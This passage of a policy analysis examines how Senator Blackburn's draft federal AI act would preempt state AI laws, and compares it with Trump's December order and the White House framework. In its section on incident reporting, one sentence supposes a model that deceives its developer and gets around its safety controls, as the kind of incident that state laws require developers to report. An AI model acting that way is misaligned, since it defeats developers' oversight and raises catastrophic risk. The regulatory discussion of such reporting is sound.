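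States could also keep passing laws on replicas outside expressive works. A radio advertisement in which a singer's cloned voice recommends a mattress is probably not an expressive work, though this would be less clear if the advertiser had set the recommendation to an original song.

### Titles without a preemption clause

Titles I, VI and VIII have no clause on preemption, but courts could still find that they displace a state law in any of three situations:

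- Nobody can obey both the state and federal rules.
- The state rule is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.
- Federal law covers a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules.

Under Title I, state laws could conflict with federal rules once the FTC wrote its chatbot safeguards. If the FTC required chatbots to keep talking to a suicidal user while showing a crisis line, and a state required them to end the conversation immediately, the federal rule would override the state rule.

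The second situation is harder to predict. In 2000, the Supreme Court blocked a suit against Honda by a driver whose car had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have taken that choice away. If the FTC deliberately let developers choose among several safeguards, developers could make the same argument against a state law that required one of them.

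A developer might argue that Title VI fits the third situation by comparing AI testing with nuclear safety, where states cannot set their own radiation standards for power plants. The comparison is weak because Title VI creates a temporary program to gather evidence for later rules and sets no safety standards itself, so it hardly fills the field.

Title VIII would add a federal audit to any that states require. In 2026, California adopted what its governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). A company could have one auditor check its hiring software against California's standards and another check it for political bias under Title VIII. Congress could reduce the cost by letting one audit satisfy both laws.

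### What section 1701 protects

Section 1701 is headed "Preemption", but it only limits preemption. It takes precedence over the rest of the act and protects general laws, including those that "may address artificial intelligence". Its examples include common law and "a scheme of sectoral governance", which presumably means the rules for a particular industry, such as insurance or medicine.

The draft does not define "generally applicable". Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, writes that the most anyone can say for sure is that the term describes laws that do not single out AI. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, is probably not generally applicable, because it places new duties specifically on AI companies. Bullock found no court decisions that help much with harder cases, and he expects courts to disagree about them.

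A 2025 Illinois law that bars companies from offering therapy by AI is one of those harder cases. A company could argue that the law singles out AI. Illinois could answer that the law is part of how the state regulates therapists, which is sectoral governance, and that section 1701 expressly includes laws that address AI.

Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen expects state rules on bias audits, automated decisions and transparency, including those in Colorado, Illinois and New York, to survive under section 1701, according to Duball in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. But many of those rules apply specifically to AI or automated software, so the section would not protect them under Bullock's narrower definition.

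Leong's prediction is still probably right. A law outside section 1701 loses that section's protection, but something else in the draft would still have to displace it, and for most AI laws nothing does. A developer could argue that Congress, by protecting general laws, implied that it meant to displace AI-specific ones, and could cite the act's full name, which includes the goal of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The best answer is section 505(e), which protects state chatbot laws. Those laws are specific to AI, so Congress can't have meant to displace every AI-specific law.

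Section 1701 also conflicts with the clause on digital replicas. Suppose a state's highest court first recognized a common-law claim over AI voices in songs in 2029. Section 1202(g) would displace the claim because it did not exist before enactment. But section 1701 overrides every other provision, and common law is the first example it gives of state law it preserves. A singer would argue that her claim survives, while the record company would argue that Congress would not write a preemption clause and then cancel it in a later section.

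The Honda case helps the company a little. The statute in that case preserved common-law liability, but the Court held that this did not rule out preemption. Section 1701 has stronger wording, so the singer would still have a reasonable argument. Adding "except as provided in section 1202(g)" would resolve the question.

### The frontier AI clause that disappeared

The proposal that Senator Blackburn's office described in December would have displaced the best-known state laws on powerful AI. Its fourth section would have made large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, do three things:

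- write and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk
- publish reports about their models
- report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security

In return, it would have preempted state rules on how these developers manage catastrophic risk.

The March text drops the entire section of the December plan that required risk plans and preempted state laws on catastrophic risk. Title VI comes from a different part of that plan, the Energy Department's testing program. National Law Review reported that the bill would preempt those laws, but it was describing the December version.

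Blackburn's decision to drop the federal duties and the preemption together makes some sense. When Congress has displaced state laws, it has usually put a federal rule in their place, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Supreme Court has also held that Congress can't forbid states to pass laws on a subject unless it also regulates the private parties involved. The December plan would have met that requirement. Congress could probably also attach a preemption clause to Title VI, since it regulates developers, but state rules on public risk plans and incident reports would then disappear without a federal replacement.

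### How existing state laws would fare

The table shows how the draft would affect five state AI laws and an ordinary consumer protection statute. The last two rows cover hypothetical laws that would lose at least part of their effect.

| State law | Status | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 | Kept | Title VI has no preemption clause, and developers can obey both |
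| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Probably kept | Companies can obey both; whether section 505(e) protects it is uncertain |
| New York's RAISE Act, on catastrophic risk | Signed in December 2025; due to start in January 2027 | Kept | Same as SB 53 |
| Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | Passed in 2024; postponed in 2025 | Kept | Title VIII has no preemption clause and covers a different kind of bias |
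| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, on voices and likenesses | In force since July 2024 | Kept | Section 1202(g) spares claims that exist before enactment |
| Tennessee's Consumer Protection Act | In force since 1977 | Kept | Section 1701 protects general laws |
| Invented: a right to sue over AI voices in songs, passed after enactment | — | Displaced, unless section 1701 saves it | Section 1202(g) |
| Invented: immunity for AI developers that publish a safety plan | — | Cannot block federal suits | Section 734 |

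SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. It could come closest to conflicting with Title VI if a developer's risk report depended on classified results from the Energy Department. But SB 53 lets developers omit information to protect national security, so they could comply with both.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53, which is still new, as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies power to check their claims. Title VI has a similar purpose but would produce much of its evidence in classified tests. Keeping SB 53 would therefore give the public some information that the federal program would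 not.

California's companion chatbot law requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors, while the draft's Title V requires one every 30 minutes for all users. A company that followed the federal schedule would meet both reminder requirements. But unlike Title V, the California law also requires a plan for conversations about suicide and lets injured users sue.

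Section 505(e) protects a state law that is "at least as protective" as Title V, without specifying whether to compare whole laws or individual rules. A company could argue that the California law as a whole is less protective because it does not bar minors from companion apps. Even if a court agreed, the company would still have to show a conflict. It probably couldn't, because California's law does not give companies a right to serve minors. The clause would be clearer if it compared individual rules.

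By mid-September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several more bills on chatbots and audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The legislature had also passed a bill to stop employers from relying only on automated software to discipline or fire workers. Title II would require many of those employers to report AI-related layoffs, but it would not stop a state from restricting how they decide whom to fire.

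As passed in 2024, Colorado's law would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, such as hiring software that unfairly rejects older applicants. Legislators postponed it while they debated narrower versions. The draft has no clause that would stop such mandates, whether in the original law or a narrower version. This is awkward for supporters such as Mike Davis, founder of the conservative Article III Project, who praised Blackburn's bill for acting on a policy of stopping "coercive" mandates on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

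Bullock uses Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example of a law that might or might not be generally applicable. It covers voice imitations made with any technology, but legislators clearly passed it because of AI. Under Blackburn's draft, this question would matter little for the existing law, because section 1202(g) separately preserves it. The question could matter if Tennessee later expanded the law. For instance, a new claim against the makers of AI films would survive only if section 1701 protected it.

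Tennessee's consumer protection law is the easiest case because the state could still use it against deceptive companies, such as a wellness app that falsely advertised that dietitians checked its answers. Section 419(b)(6) would bar the state only from using the law to enforce Title IV's duty of care. The state could still sue a platform that deceived parents about its safety features.

### The promise of one rulebook

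Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the draft would override "at least some" state AI laws. This is closer to the text than the statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office that the draft would "create one rulebook". Some outside descriptions also suggest a single rulebook, including one from Latham & Watkins, which lists "preempting state law" among the draft's broad implications.

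The draft would mostly add rules for large AI developers. If a model deceives its developer and gets around its safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, California normally gives the developer 15 days to report the incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and all three states focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Title VI would not replace any of these reports, and the Energy Department could also demand the model's weights.

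Congress could simplify incident reporting without preempting state law. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal incident reporting rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. Title VI contains no such rule, so developers could not use this option.

Repealing Section 230 would give states more power because the statute bars state claims that are inconsistent with its protections. After repeal, a state could make platforms pay damages for failing to remove an AI-generated libel within 24 hours of a complaint. Another state could choose 48 hours, and a third could require a court order first. The First Amendment would still limit these laws.

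The draft would make protection more uniform in one sense, by giving everyone the same minimum. A teenager in a state with no chatbot law would get the same regular reminders as one in California. With a national minimum in place, some states might decide not to write their own rules, but others still could. A company that wanted one product nationwide would then have to design it to meet the strictest state's rules.

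Politics may explain the choice. Ariel Fox Johnson, a privacy lawyer, told Duball that lawmakers may understand how difficult it would be to set a federal ceiling on children's protections, since states have passed many such laws and Congress few. Several of the source bills also have Democratic sponsors, who would be less likely to support a version that overrode their states' laws.

### The argument that it preempts too little

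Companies that want a national standard could fairly complain that the draft adds federal duties without relieving them of state ones. They may have to track dozens of laws with different definitions and deadlines. A large developer can hire lawyers to do this, but a startup with five employees may avoid some states or delay its product. The burden is also growing. California's governor finished acting on another round of AI and privacy bills by September 30, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

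Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, by the former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball, would instead bar states for three years from passing laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. In exchange, large developers would have to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, and developers of widely used models would have to publish how they intend their models to behave. States could still decide how their schools and therapists use AI.

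Ball's proposal would keep common law and other general laws, which he thinks can handle most injuries for the next few years. The Cato Institute similarly argues that existing law already covers many concerns about fraud and discrimination. On this view, a bank whose software rejects Black applicants because of their race is already breaking the law, and a separate AI statute adds paperwork.

One reply is that general laws often apply only after someone has been harmed. They also require the victim to know what happened. A rejected applicant may never learn that software scored her application, and so have no reason to sue. Disclosure rules like Colorado's are meant to solve that problem.

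State rules also overlap more than one would expect from the number of laws. A company can follow the strictest notice rule, such as the 30-minute reminder, in every state. Ball concedes that it is hard to know what to preempt when the country has not decided what it wants from AI policy.

The complaint is strongest for catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment describes an economic theory that each issue belongs with the most local government able to manage it. A state can manage how its schools use chatbots, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon in Ohio also endangers people elsewhere. State laws on catastrophic risk are also similar enough for one federal law to replace them, as the December plan proposed. Restoring that proposal would bring the draft closer to Blackburn's promise, provided the federal duties were at least as strong as the state laws they replaced.

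### The argument that it preempts too much

Other critics object to any plan that protects only generally applicable laws. Just Security's *Beware AI Preemption Trap* notes that 38 states have adopted nearly 100 AI measures because their legislators decided that existing law was not enough. The article describes preemption as a strategy the industry turned to after failing to persuade states that they needed no AI-specific laws. House Democrats have introduced a rival bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, to make sure states can keep passing AI safeguards, according to Biometric Update.

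These critics could find two real problems in Blackburn's draft. Section 1202(g) would stop states from responding to new uses of cloned voices in songs and films, even if the federal right proved too weak. The vague wording of section 1701 could also lead to years of lawsuits. A developer sued under SB 53 might argue that Congress meant to displace the law because it is not generally applicable. The developer would probably lose, but the case could delay enforcement.

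A supporter of the draft could reply that the objection applies much more to the White House's later call for broad preemption than to this text. Sections 441 and 505(e) let states go further than the federal rules on children and chatbots, the subjects where states have been most active. A national standard for digital replicas also has a practical advantage, since a song reaches every state on the day of its release.

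That reply is convincing for most of the draft, but it doesn't justify the uncertainty about section 1701. Adding one sentence would remove most of that uncertainty: "Except as this Act expressly provides, nothing in it preempts a state law that a person can obey while also obeying this Act."

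## How the draft compares with the executive order and the White House framework

Blackburn says her draft would turn President Trump's December order into law. But the order mainly called for a federal law that overrides state AI rules, and the draft would override very few. Two days after she released it, the White House published recommendations that would override many more. They also contradict the draft on copyright and would place far fewer duties on AI companies.

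### What the December order set in motion

The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it US policy to stay ahead in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". It says that 50 sets of state rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate business beyond their borders. It also says that states are forcing companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and cites Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example.

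Only Congress can pass the national law that Trump wants. The executive order gave federal officials one task to prepare for that law and several others to restrain state laws in the meantime.

| Task | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Secretary of Commerce | March 11, 2026 |
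| Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states with laws on that list | Secretary of Commerce | March 11, 2026 |
| Consider similar conditions on other grants | All agencies | None |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start within 90 days of the Commerce list |
| Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | FTC | March 11, 2026 |
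| Recommend a national law to Congress | Two White House advisers | None |

None of these steps overrides a state law by itself. An executive order, unlike a federal statute, only instructs the executive branch. A federal agency can override state rules by regulation only if Congress has given it power over the subject. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, therefore took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed the order.

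The task force has to persuade judges. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms are in other states. The order also suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws, but few federal regulations deal with AI.

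The broadband condition covers money left over after states have paid to build networks under a federal program of about $42 billion. States could argue that Congress never made this money depend on their AI laws. For other grants, the order proposes that a state with an AI law could still receive the grant if it promises not to enforce the law while the grant lasts.

The FTC's task relies on an unusual theory that when a state makes a company change accurate AI output, it can be requiring deception, which federal law forbids. Suppose hiring software accurately predicts which applicants will stay for five years but ranks older people lower, and a state makes the employer adjust the scores. On the order's reasoning, the adjusted scores could be false and therefore deceptive. The state could reply that the employer deceives nobody if it explains how it calculates the scores. An FTC policy statement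 wouldn't settle the matter, because courts don't have to follow it.

The FCC has even less to do, since it only has to open a proceeding and decide whether to adopt a standard. It regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, so a state could also challenge its authority over AI models.

The Attorney General set up the task force in January 2026, and the legislative recommendation followed in March. States kept passing AI laws after the order, including New York's RAISE Act later the same month and several California laws in 2026.

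The order also barred the advisers from proposing to override lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These limits don't apply to the task force, which could still challenge a child safety law that the Attorney General considered unlawful.

### What the White House asked Congress to do

The recommendation became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes as a direct follow-up to the December order. The framework is four pages long and has no legal force. Its seven parts cover children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation, workers and state laws.

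Some of the recommendations would help AI companies directly. Congress would set up regulatory sandboxes, programs that let companies test products under relaxed rules, and would put federal datasets into formats suitable for training AI. It would also speed up permits for data centers and their on-site power plants. Other proposals would help small businesses adopt AI and strengthen law enforcement against AI scams aimed at groups such as older people.

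On state laws, the framework would have Congress override those that "impose undue burdens". It describes three things states should not do:

- **Regulate AI development.** SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans, would almost certainly fall under this ban.
- **Unduly burden the use of AI for something that is lawful without it.** A landlord may read rental applications, so a state might not be able to require a special report whenever software reads them instead.
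- **Penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct.** If a fraudster used a general voice generator to imitate someone's grandson, a state could prosecute the fraudster but not fine the developer.

States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety against AI companies. They would also keep zoning powers over data centers and control over how their police and schools use AI.

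The framework is less clear than the order about child safety laws that apply only to AI. The order directed the advisers not to override state child safety rules, while the framework explicitly protects only "generally applicable" ones. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, fits the order's exception better than the framework's.

| State law | A proposal that followed the order | The framework | Blackburn's draft |
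|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on catastrophic risk | Override, if it conflicts with the "minimally burdensome" policy | Almost certainly override | Keep |
| Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | Probably override | Probably override | Keep |
| SB 243, on companion chatbots | Keep the child safety rules | Unclear | Probably keep |
| A general consumer protection law | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Zoning limits on data centers | Keep | Keep | Keep |

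Daily Herald's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reported that House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the White House framework. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* also supports it, presenting a single standard as part of the country's competition with China. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls it "thin on details". That criticism is fair, particularly of the phrase "undue burdens". A yearly safety report might be trivial for Google but take a five-person company a month, and the framework gives Congress no test for deciding which burdens are undue.

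### The three plans side by side

Alston & Bird finds that the draft generally reflects the framework's priorities but differs notably on copyright, developer liability and Section 230. The table shows that the two documents also differ on state laws, political bias and testing.

| Subject | December order | White House framework | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Override those that conflict with federal policy, with exceptions | Override unduly burdensome ones; keep general laws | Keep nearly all |
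| Developer liability | Not mentioned | Avoid "open-ended liability" in child safety rules; no state penalties for other people's crimes | Duty of care for chatbots; product liability for all AI |
| Section 230 and speech | Prevent censorship; Section 230 not mentioned | Stop federal officials from pressuring AI companies over content; Section 230 not mentioned | Repeal Section 230 after two years |
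| Children | Protect them; leave state child safety laws alone | Parental tools, age checks, and features to reduce exploitation and self-harm | Duty of care for platforms; age checks for all chatbot users; no AI companions for minors |
| Copyright | "Respected", without details | Let courts decide whether training is fair use | No fair use defense for unauthorized training |
| Digital replicas | Not mentioned | Consider a federal right, with clear exceptions for protected speech | Create a federal right |
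| Political bias | Oppose state laws that build bias into models | Bar the government from pressing companies to change content for partisan reasons | Yearly audits of high-risk AI; neutral models for federal agencies |
| Testing powerful models | Not mentioned | Give national security agencies enough expertise and have them consult developers | Compulsory federal testing program |
| New regulators | None | No new rulemaking body | None at first, but new powers for existing agencies |

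The draft and the framework are closest on electricity bills. Both would protect households from the cost of new data centers, although the framework also calls for faster permits, which Title XI does not provide. Both also support giving parents more control over children's accounts.

On jobs, the framework calls for more federal study of how AI changes the tasks workers do, and recommends "non-regulatory methods" for adding AI to training programs. Title II's compulsory reports would be a much more burdensome way to collect information. Senator Warner's proposal for voluntarily provided data is closer to the White House's approach.

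### Copyright and liability

The clearest conflict is over copyright. The White House believes that training AI on copyrighted works is legal, but it acknowledges the opposing arguments and wants courts to decide. It says Congress "should not take any actions that would impact" the courts' decision. Title XV of the draft would decide the question in favor of copyright owners.

The White House argued in its announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), that AI has to "make fair use of what it learns" to improve. Blackburn's reason, according to her office, is that creators need protection from exploitation.

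As a partial compromise, the framework suggests letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group. Competing publishers that agree on a price can normally be sued for price-fixing, but Congress could exempt them from those antitrust suits. However, the White House does not want the law to specify when a license is necessary. If courts decided that training is fair use, an AI company could refuse the group's price and train on the books anyway.

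After Ross Intelligence lost its appeal in September, leaving the copyright issue to the courts looks riskier for developers than it did in March. Copyright owners have a better chance of winning even without Title XV.

The White House warns Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content" and open-ended liability that could cause excessive litigation. The warning appears in the section on children, so it applies most directly to Title IV's duty of care for platforms. Requiring "reasonable care" over any feature that keeps minors online is close to what the White House wants Congress to avoid. The same reasoning counts against Title I, which imposes an even broader duty and does not list the harms it covers.

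In the voice generator example, the framework would stop a state from fining the developer for the fraud. But under Title VII, the grandmother could sue the developer and recover her losses if she proved that the product was defective and that criminals' misuse of it was foreseeable. Blackburn defends the cost of such suits with the same comparison to other industries that she makes for Title I.

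A precise rule, such as one requiring a chatbot to show a crisis line after a mention of suicide, is cheaper to follow and easier to defend in court. But Congress can't list every dangerous design in advance, and a general duty would cover the ones it missed. A duty of care with a safe harbor for companies that follow specific FTC rules would address much of the White House's objection while still protecting victims of designs Congress didn't foresee.

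### Age checks, speech and testing

The White House and Blackburn both want age checks, but of different kinds. The framework suggests "parental attestation", in which a parent confirms a child's age. A mother could tell a chatbot company that her son is 15, and the company could give him a version for teenagers. Her word would probably not satisfy Title V, which requires age checks that reliably separate adults from minors. Title V would also require her to prove her own age before she could use the chatbot.

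The framework's method is better for privacy but easier to cheat. A 15-year-old could pretend to be his mother unless the company checked her identity, and that check would bring back some of the privacy risk. The method would still suit uses such as homework help, where a mistake would do little damage.

On speech, the White House is mainly concerned about government pressure. In its announcement, it warns against AI becoming "a vehicle for government to dictate right and wrong-think", and its framework would give Americans a way to seek redress when agencies try to dictate what an AI platform tells people. This is hard to reconcile with Title VIII. Suppose an audit found that a chatbot wrote warmer answers about Democrats, and an FTC official urged the company to change them. The official would be enforcing Blackburn's idea of neutrality, but the company could describe the request as the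 kind of coercion the White House wants Congress to ban.

Title VIII would not require the company to agree, but an informal request from the FTC could still be hard to refuse. Title XVI causes less conflict because it covers only the government's purchases.

The two plans also differ on dangerous models. Title VI of the draft would make testing compulsory, while the framework proposes no compulsory tests. It would instead have national security agencies learn what the most advanced models can do and consult their developers about the risks. Trump's June order on voluntary reviews took the same approach as the framework. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier version weeks before.

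At least one House Republican has also gone into more detail than the White House. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Representative Obernolte's office, opens with a title on governing frontier AI that defines catastrophic risk, safety incidents and independent verification organizations.

Blackburn's draft would create no new rulemaking agency, which weakens the objection to new regulators. Latham & Watkins notes that the White House also wants to rely on existing agencies. But the draft would have the FTC write chatbot safeguards and decide which AI systems are high-risk, and the Energy Department could recommend a new agency in its plan for permanent oversight. These powers go well beyond the industry-led standards that the White House prefers.

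### Whether the draft "codifies" the order

Codifying an executive order normally means writing its policy into a statute so that a later president can't cancel it. The draft does this for the July 2025 order on federal purchases of AI, not for the December order. In the March summary from Senator Blackburn's office, the word "codifies" appears only in the entry for Title XVI, which covers those purchases. The claim that the draft codifies the December order comes from her press releases.

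The draft does have some basis in the December order, in which Trump called for a national framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects copyright and safeguards communities. Those aims correspond closely to Blackburn's "4 Cs" of children, creators, conservatives and communities. The draft's clauses letting states set stricter protections for children also fit the order's exception for child safety. Title XI, which addresses electricity bills, fits the aim of safeguarding communities, though the order doesn't mention those bills.

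Other provisions have no counterpart in the order, including those that repeal Section 230, make developers liable for defective products, and require testing models for loss of control and counting layoffs. The order's aims are so general that supporters could use them to justify almost any AI bill, including these provisions, each of which arguably protects one of the four groups. For example, if Congress believed that training on books was fair use, it could let developers train on every book for free and still say that the law respected copyright.

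The draft also omits the order's main request, a law that forbids conflicting state rules. It would leave most state AI laws in place, including the Colorado law that Trump singled out. Barnes & Thornburg advised clients not to assume they could retire their state AI compliance programs. Mike Davis of the Article III Project nevertheless said, in a statement published by Blackburn's office, that the order's policy was to "end the 50-state patchwork" and that her bill "puts that vision into action".

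Blackburn's claim that her plan would "codify" the order was more accurate when her office first made it on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. The March announcement repeated the claim in nearly the same words, although Blackburn had by then removed most of the plan's preemption.

The call for minimal burden is the hardest part of the order to reconcile with the draft. Consider a listed company that trains a very large model and offers it as a chatbot. Under the draft text from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, it would have to:

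- check the age of every user
- get permission for the copyrighted works in its training data
- give the Energy Department its model weights on request
- report AI-related job changes every quarter
- defend itself against product liability suits in federal court

A developer covered by California's SB 53 would still have to follow it. Blackburn could argue that "minimally burdensome" means no heavier than necessary, and that protecting children and creators requires the draft's duties. Making a developer responsible for a defect it knew about is easy to justify on those grounds, but checking every adult's age is hardly the least burdensome way to protect children.

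It would therefore be more accurate to call the draft "inspired by the order" than to say it "codifies" the order. The draft adopts the order's broad aims but reverses its priorities by adding many federal duties and leaving most state duties in force.

### What the White House has said about the draft

Neither the framework nor the White House announcement mentions Blackburn's draft. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted that the framework was not tied to any specific bill. In the announcement, the administration said it would work with Congress to turn "this framework", meaning its own recommendations, into a law that Trump could sign.

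Blackburn says the president asked her to draft a starting point. That does not mean he approved the result, and the White House framework, published two days after her draft, opposed her position on copyright.

The White House has been more willing to support individual parts of the draft. In June, it offered to back the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act in return for preemption.

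## Blackburn's changing position and the draft's path through Congress

Blackburn was an unlikely partner for the White House in June 2026, because a year earlier she had led the Senate in rejecting a freeze on state AI laws. In between, she published a plan that would override some important state laws, then a draft that would keep almost all of them. Parts of the draft have advanced as separate bills, but the draft as a whole has made little visible progress. Blackburn will leave the Senate in January 2027 to become governor of Tennessee.

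### The 2025 freeze and a one-day compromise

In May 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It included no federal AI rules to replace them. At a hearing that month on the NO FAKES Act, Blackburn said that Tennessee needed its own protections and that Congress could not call for a moratorium before it passed a preemptive federal law.

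Senator Cruz rewrote the freeze for the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. On June 29, Blackburn agreed with him on a milder version. According to Axios (2025), it would last five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. The exemption would cover only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

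Tennessee could have lost its ELVIS Act under that condition. A company selling voice-cloning software could argue that a ban on unauthorized clones burdens its product far more than it burdens a recording studio. According to a critical analysis that the Senate Commerce Committee posted online, the compromise would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

Senator Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that the deal would affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies. She also thought the Commerce Secretary could use the broadband money to force states to accept the freeze.

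Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She said "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed preemptive laws such as KOSA and an online privacy framework, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

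She then joined Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the freeze completely. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

Fewer senators opposed the idea than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the freeze after the compromise collapsed. He told the Senate that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and he partly blamed "outside interests" for its failure, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

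Blackburn explained her position at more length in an article after the vote, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*. She praised an Arkansas law against AI-generated sexual images of real people and a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk people. She wrote that more than two dozen states had enacted AI safeguards in the previous year, and that they had "every right" to act until Congress passed preemptive laws.

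### From "AI amnesty" to "one rulebook"

In September 2025, Cruz vowed to revive the ten-year freeze, according to Biometric Update. House Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. Trump signed the December order a few days later, and Blackburn published her summary on December 19.

In her office's announcement, Blackburn credited Trump with asking for federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty". Her allies used "amnesty" to mean the kind of freeze the Senate had rejected. The broadcaster Steve Bannon, one of the plan's first two endorsers, praised her in the same announcement for leading the fight against it. Blackburn said she looked forward to introducing the act "in the new year".

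In January, Blackburn still opposed a freeze, telling The Washington Times (2026) that it was a "really bad idea" to stop states from enforcing their laws while everyone waited for Congress. She also said she had supported federal preemption since 2012, when she and Peter Welch, then both in the House, worked on a consumer privacy bill.

The March draft dropped most of the preemption in the December summary. Blackburn had been working with the White House on the text and expected further negotiation, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*. A White House spokesperson told Roll Call about "productive conversations with legislators" but did not directly address her proposal.

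Blackburn campaigned for the draft throughout April. She told Mitchell (2026), in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump’s Federal AI Guidebook*, that it was "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee." She expected "additions and subtractions" and hoped for a law by the fall, but said she would insist on the GUARD Act and the Senate's version of KOSA. She didn't name the repeal of Section 230 or the copyright rules as conditions.

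On April 22, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said the draft would meet the "six key objectives" of the White House framework, which cover children, communities, creators, censorship, innovation and workers. That list omits the framework's recommendation to override state laws. Five days later, in an article calling for one rulebook, Blackburn still described the bias audits as covering "protected characteristics", as her December plan had.

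By June, Blackburn was "spearheading" talks with the White House on a package combining preemption with KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification, her spokesperson told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The spokesperson said the package would not be "blanket pre-emption" of every law on AI or child safety. Her office called this "subject-matter" preemption, according to the James Madison Institute. Under this approach, Congress might override state rules on cloned voices because the NO FAKES Act covers them, but leave state rules on AI in hiring alone.

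### Whether she reversed herself

In July 2025, Blackburn praised state AI laws as safeguards, but by December she was blaming a patchwork of them for holding back innovation. This could be read as a reversal, or she may always have accepted preemption, provided that Congress protected people first. The table compares what each proposal offered with what she did.

| Proposal | New federal protections | Effect on state AI laws | Blackburn's position |
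|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year freeze, May 2025 | None | States could not enforce most of them | Opposed it |
| Five-year freeze, June 2025 | None | Same, with exceptions for laws on children and likenesses | Agreed to it, then withdrew the next day |
| Her summary, December 2025 | Many | Override those on catastrophic risk and most on digital replicas | Proposed it |
| Her draft, March 2026 | Many | Keep nearly all | Proposed it |
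| White House package, June 2026 | KOSA, NO FAKES Act and age checks | Override some, depending on the subject | Negotiated it |

The second reading fits four of the five, as well as Blackburn's earlier record. In the House, she sponsored a 2015 bill on data breaches and a 2017 bill on internet privacy that would both have overridden state laws. She also stated her condition in the middle of the 2025 fight, when it would have been simpler just to defend the states.

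The exception is the five-year compromise, which would have frozen many state laws without adding any federal protection. Blackburn may have thought its exemptions were enough, since they covered the children and musicians she talks about most. She dropped the deal once critics showed how weak those exemptions were, so agreeing to it looks more like a misjudgment than a change of principle. Still, someone who firmly believed that protections must come first would not have agreed to it.

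In 2025, Blackburn wanted Congress to pass protections before blocking state laws, but the June package would do both at once. Her language changed most, from defending state laws to promising "one federal rulebook".

### Nashville and the governor's race

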